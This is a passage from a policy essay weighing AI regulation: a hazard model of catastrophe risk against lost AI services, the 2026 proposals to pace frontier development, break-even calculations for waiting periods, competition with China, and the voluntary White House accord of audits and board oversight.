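λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of running the current model, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger. If H is the total of λ over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

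His scenario caps the danger from three companies together at about 4.9% a month. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry about 57 times that danger, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, and gets all the computing power, this takes 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. So if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

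Gan then describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. The lab spends a year only on safety research, while its computing power quadruples. It can then follow the full-speed development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out (1 = assumed level) | Can it promise both? | Loss of services over five years | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
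|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% with the cheapest such policy | 8% |

At full speed the risk is 75%. The policy in the third row cuts it to 8% but gives up 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Customers would get nothing for the first two and a half years, which would be very hard for any government to defend. The ceiling also protects less than it seems to, because a lab that stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months would run a 77% risk, slightly more than at full speed. The 8% comes from how the policy works over the whole period, not from the ceiling alone.

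These figures follow from certain judgements and are not forecasts. The 75%, the 18 months and the value of safety research come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan adds his own assumptions about computing power and how danger grows. He also assumes that the lab obeys, that someone can measure the monthly danger, and that the danger ends once the final model is complete. His paper is new, and he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, though he says he checked all the output himself.

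Gan reports risk and services separately rather than in one measure, so his results alone cannot show whether the policy passes the welfarist test. But we can roughly convert one into the other. If the full-speed risk is 75%, giving up 13% of the services is worthwhile provided a catastrophe is at least a fifth as bad as losing all AI services for five years, which it surely is. If the risk is lower throughout, and 5% at full speed, the catastrophe must be nearly three times as bad as losing those services. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it must be about 36 times as bad. Most people would still think extinction worse than that, but no longer by an overwhelming margin, and a mild loss of control might not be that bad.

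A ceiling limits the danger, but the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. At half the assumed productivity, the ceiling alone would delay development by 25 months. Rules that fix how a lab uses its computing power, such as a cap on the share used for research on more capable AI, make the dates predictable but not the risk. In Gan's scenario, one such cap raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab runs dangerous models for longer without learning how to control them.

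### What official assessments have counted

Official assessments of AI laws have tended to start with more familiar effects. The European Commission's 2021 assessment for the EU AI Act estimated that bringing a typical high-risk system, worth €170,000, into compliance would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000. Legislators added the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models later, so the assessment could not have covered them. The British government's 2023 assessment compared leaving AI to existing regulators with setting up a central one.

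To apply the welfare test to catastrophes, officials would also need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and how much the law reduces it, and to assign a value to the loss. Druzin and colleagues find that the EU Act and other existing rules deal with narrower risks, such as threats to privacy and consumer safety, and do not directly address extinction. Officials assessing those rules as written would have had little reason to estimate the risk of extinction.

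Officials can usefully analyze a rule without knowing the probabilities. When a benefit is hard to measure, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 suggests a break-even calculation of how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule. Readers can then compare that figure with the estimate of whichever expert they trust.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The letter does not say how fast is too fast. A week later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, published tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project. As Gan summarises them, a government could:

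- pause improvements to the most capable models and give all computing power to customers;
- reserve minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research;
- allow companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research;
- cap each company's existential risk at a level such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

The last proposal comes closest to the welfarist test because it limits the harm itself, but it is also the most vulnerable to disagreement among experts. If two assessors differ by a factor of 100, one may estimate a company's risk at 0.05% a month and the other at 5%, and the company's right to continue then depends on which assessor the government hires.

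Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing frontier AI development in September, and other major developers backed him (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). In a second essay on 30 November, he set out five principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

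The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. It also reports that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The power to extend would make the rule partly adaptive, as Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, though their limit would also loosen when the evidence was reassuring.

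We can calculate how much this waiting period would have to reduce the risk of extinction to break even. Even if AI would otherwise end all death, a year's delay would save lives on balance among the present population if it cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, as calculated earlier. A delay of 60 to 90 days would have to cut it by only 0.13 to 0.19 points. To justify a 90-day delay on this basis, someone who puts the risk at 10% needs to believe that the delay would remove about a fiftieth of it, while someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% needs to believe that it would remove half, which is a lot to expect from three months. If the rule delayed every new generation of models, the total delay and the required reduction would both be larger.

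The calculation assumes that nobody else takes the risk instead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Because slower American progress would give them less to copy, the article concludes that limits on American companies would shrink the American lead without necessarily eliminating it. This weakens a common objection to pacing, though the estimate of what China gains by copying is uncertain.

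Amodei's proposal also revived the worry about regulatory capture. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei has a plan to make AI trustworthy but no such plan for the officials who could switch it off, and that the rules would let established companies shut out competitors. Anthropic has at least accepted some of the burden itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, although smaller experiments continue and will recover some of the lost time. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Such limits would require a way to measure intelligence beyond the human level, and they would restrain nobody until AI came close to them.

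### The White House accord

The US government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and other summaries describe its four layers: internal controls on dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text allows for the measures to become law later.

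None of the four layers sets a limit on risk or speed, so the companies could sign without agreeing on a probability of catastrophe. The accord also passes the expected-welfare test easily if it works at all. Suppose the audits cost $1 billion a year. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, so the audits are worthwhile if they cut the yearly risk of that loss by one in 3.4 million. Supporters of nearly every rule could accept audits on those terms. But the accord would do far more harm than good if it led Congress to put off a law that would have cut the risk by a full percentage point.

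Its effect depends on details that the companies are still settling. Officials met them on 3 December, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the dates they agreed. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. Evidence of how often the controls fail could narrow the experts' disagreement, but the auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, so outsiders may see little of that evidence unless the companies publish the results.
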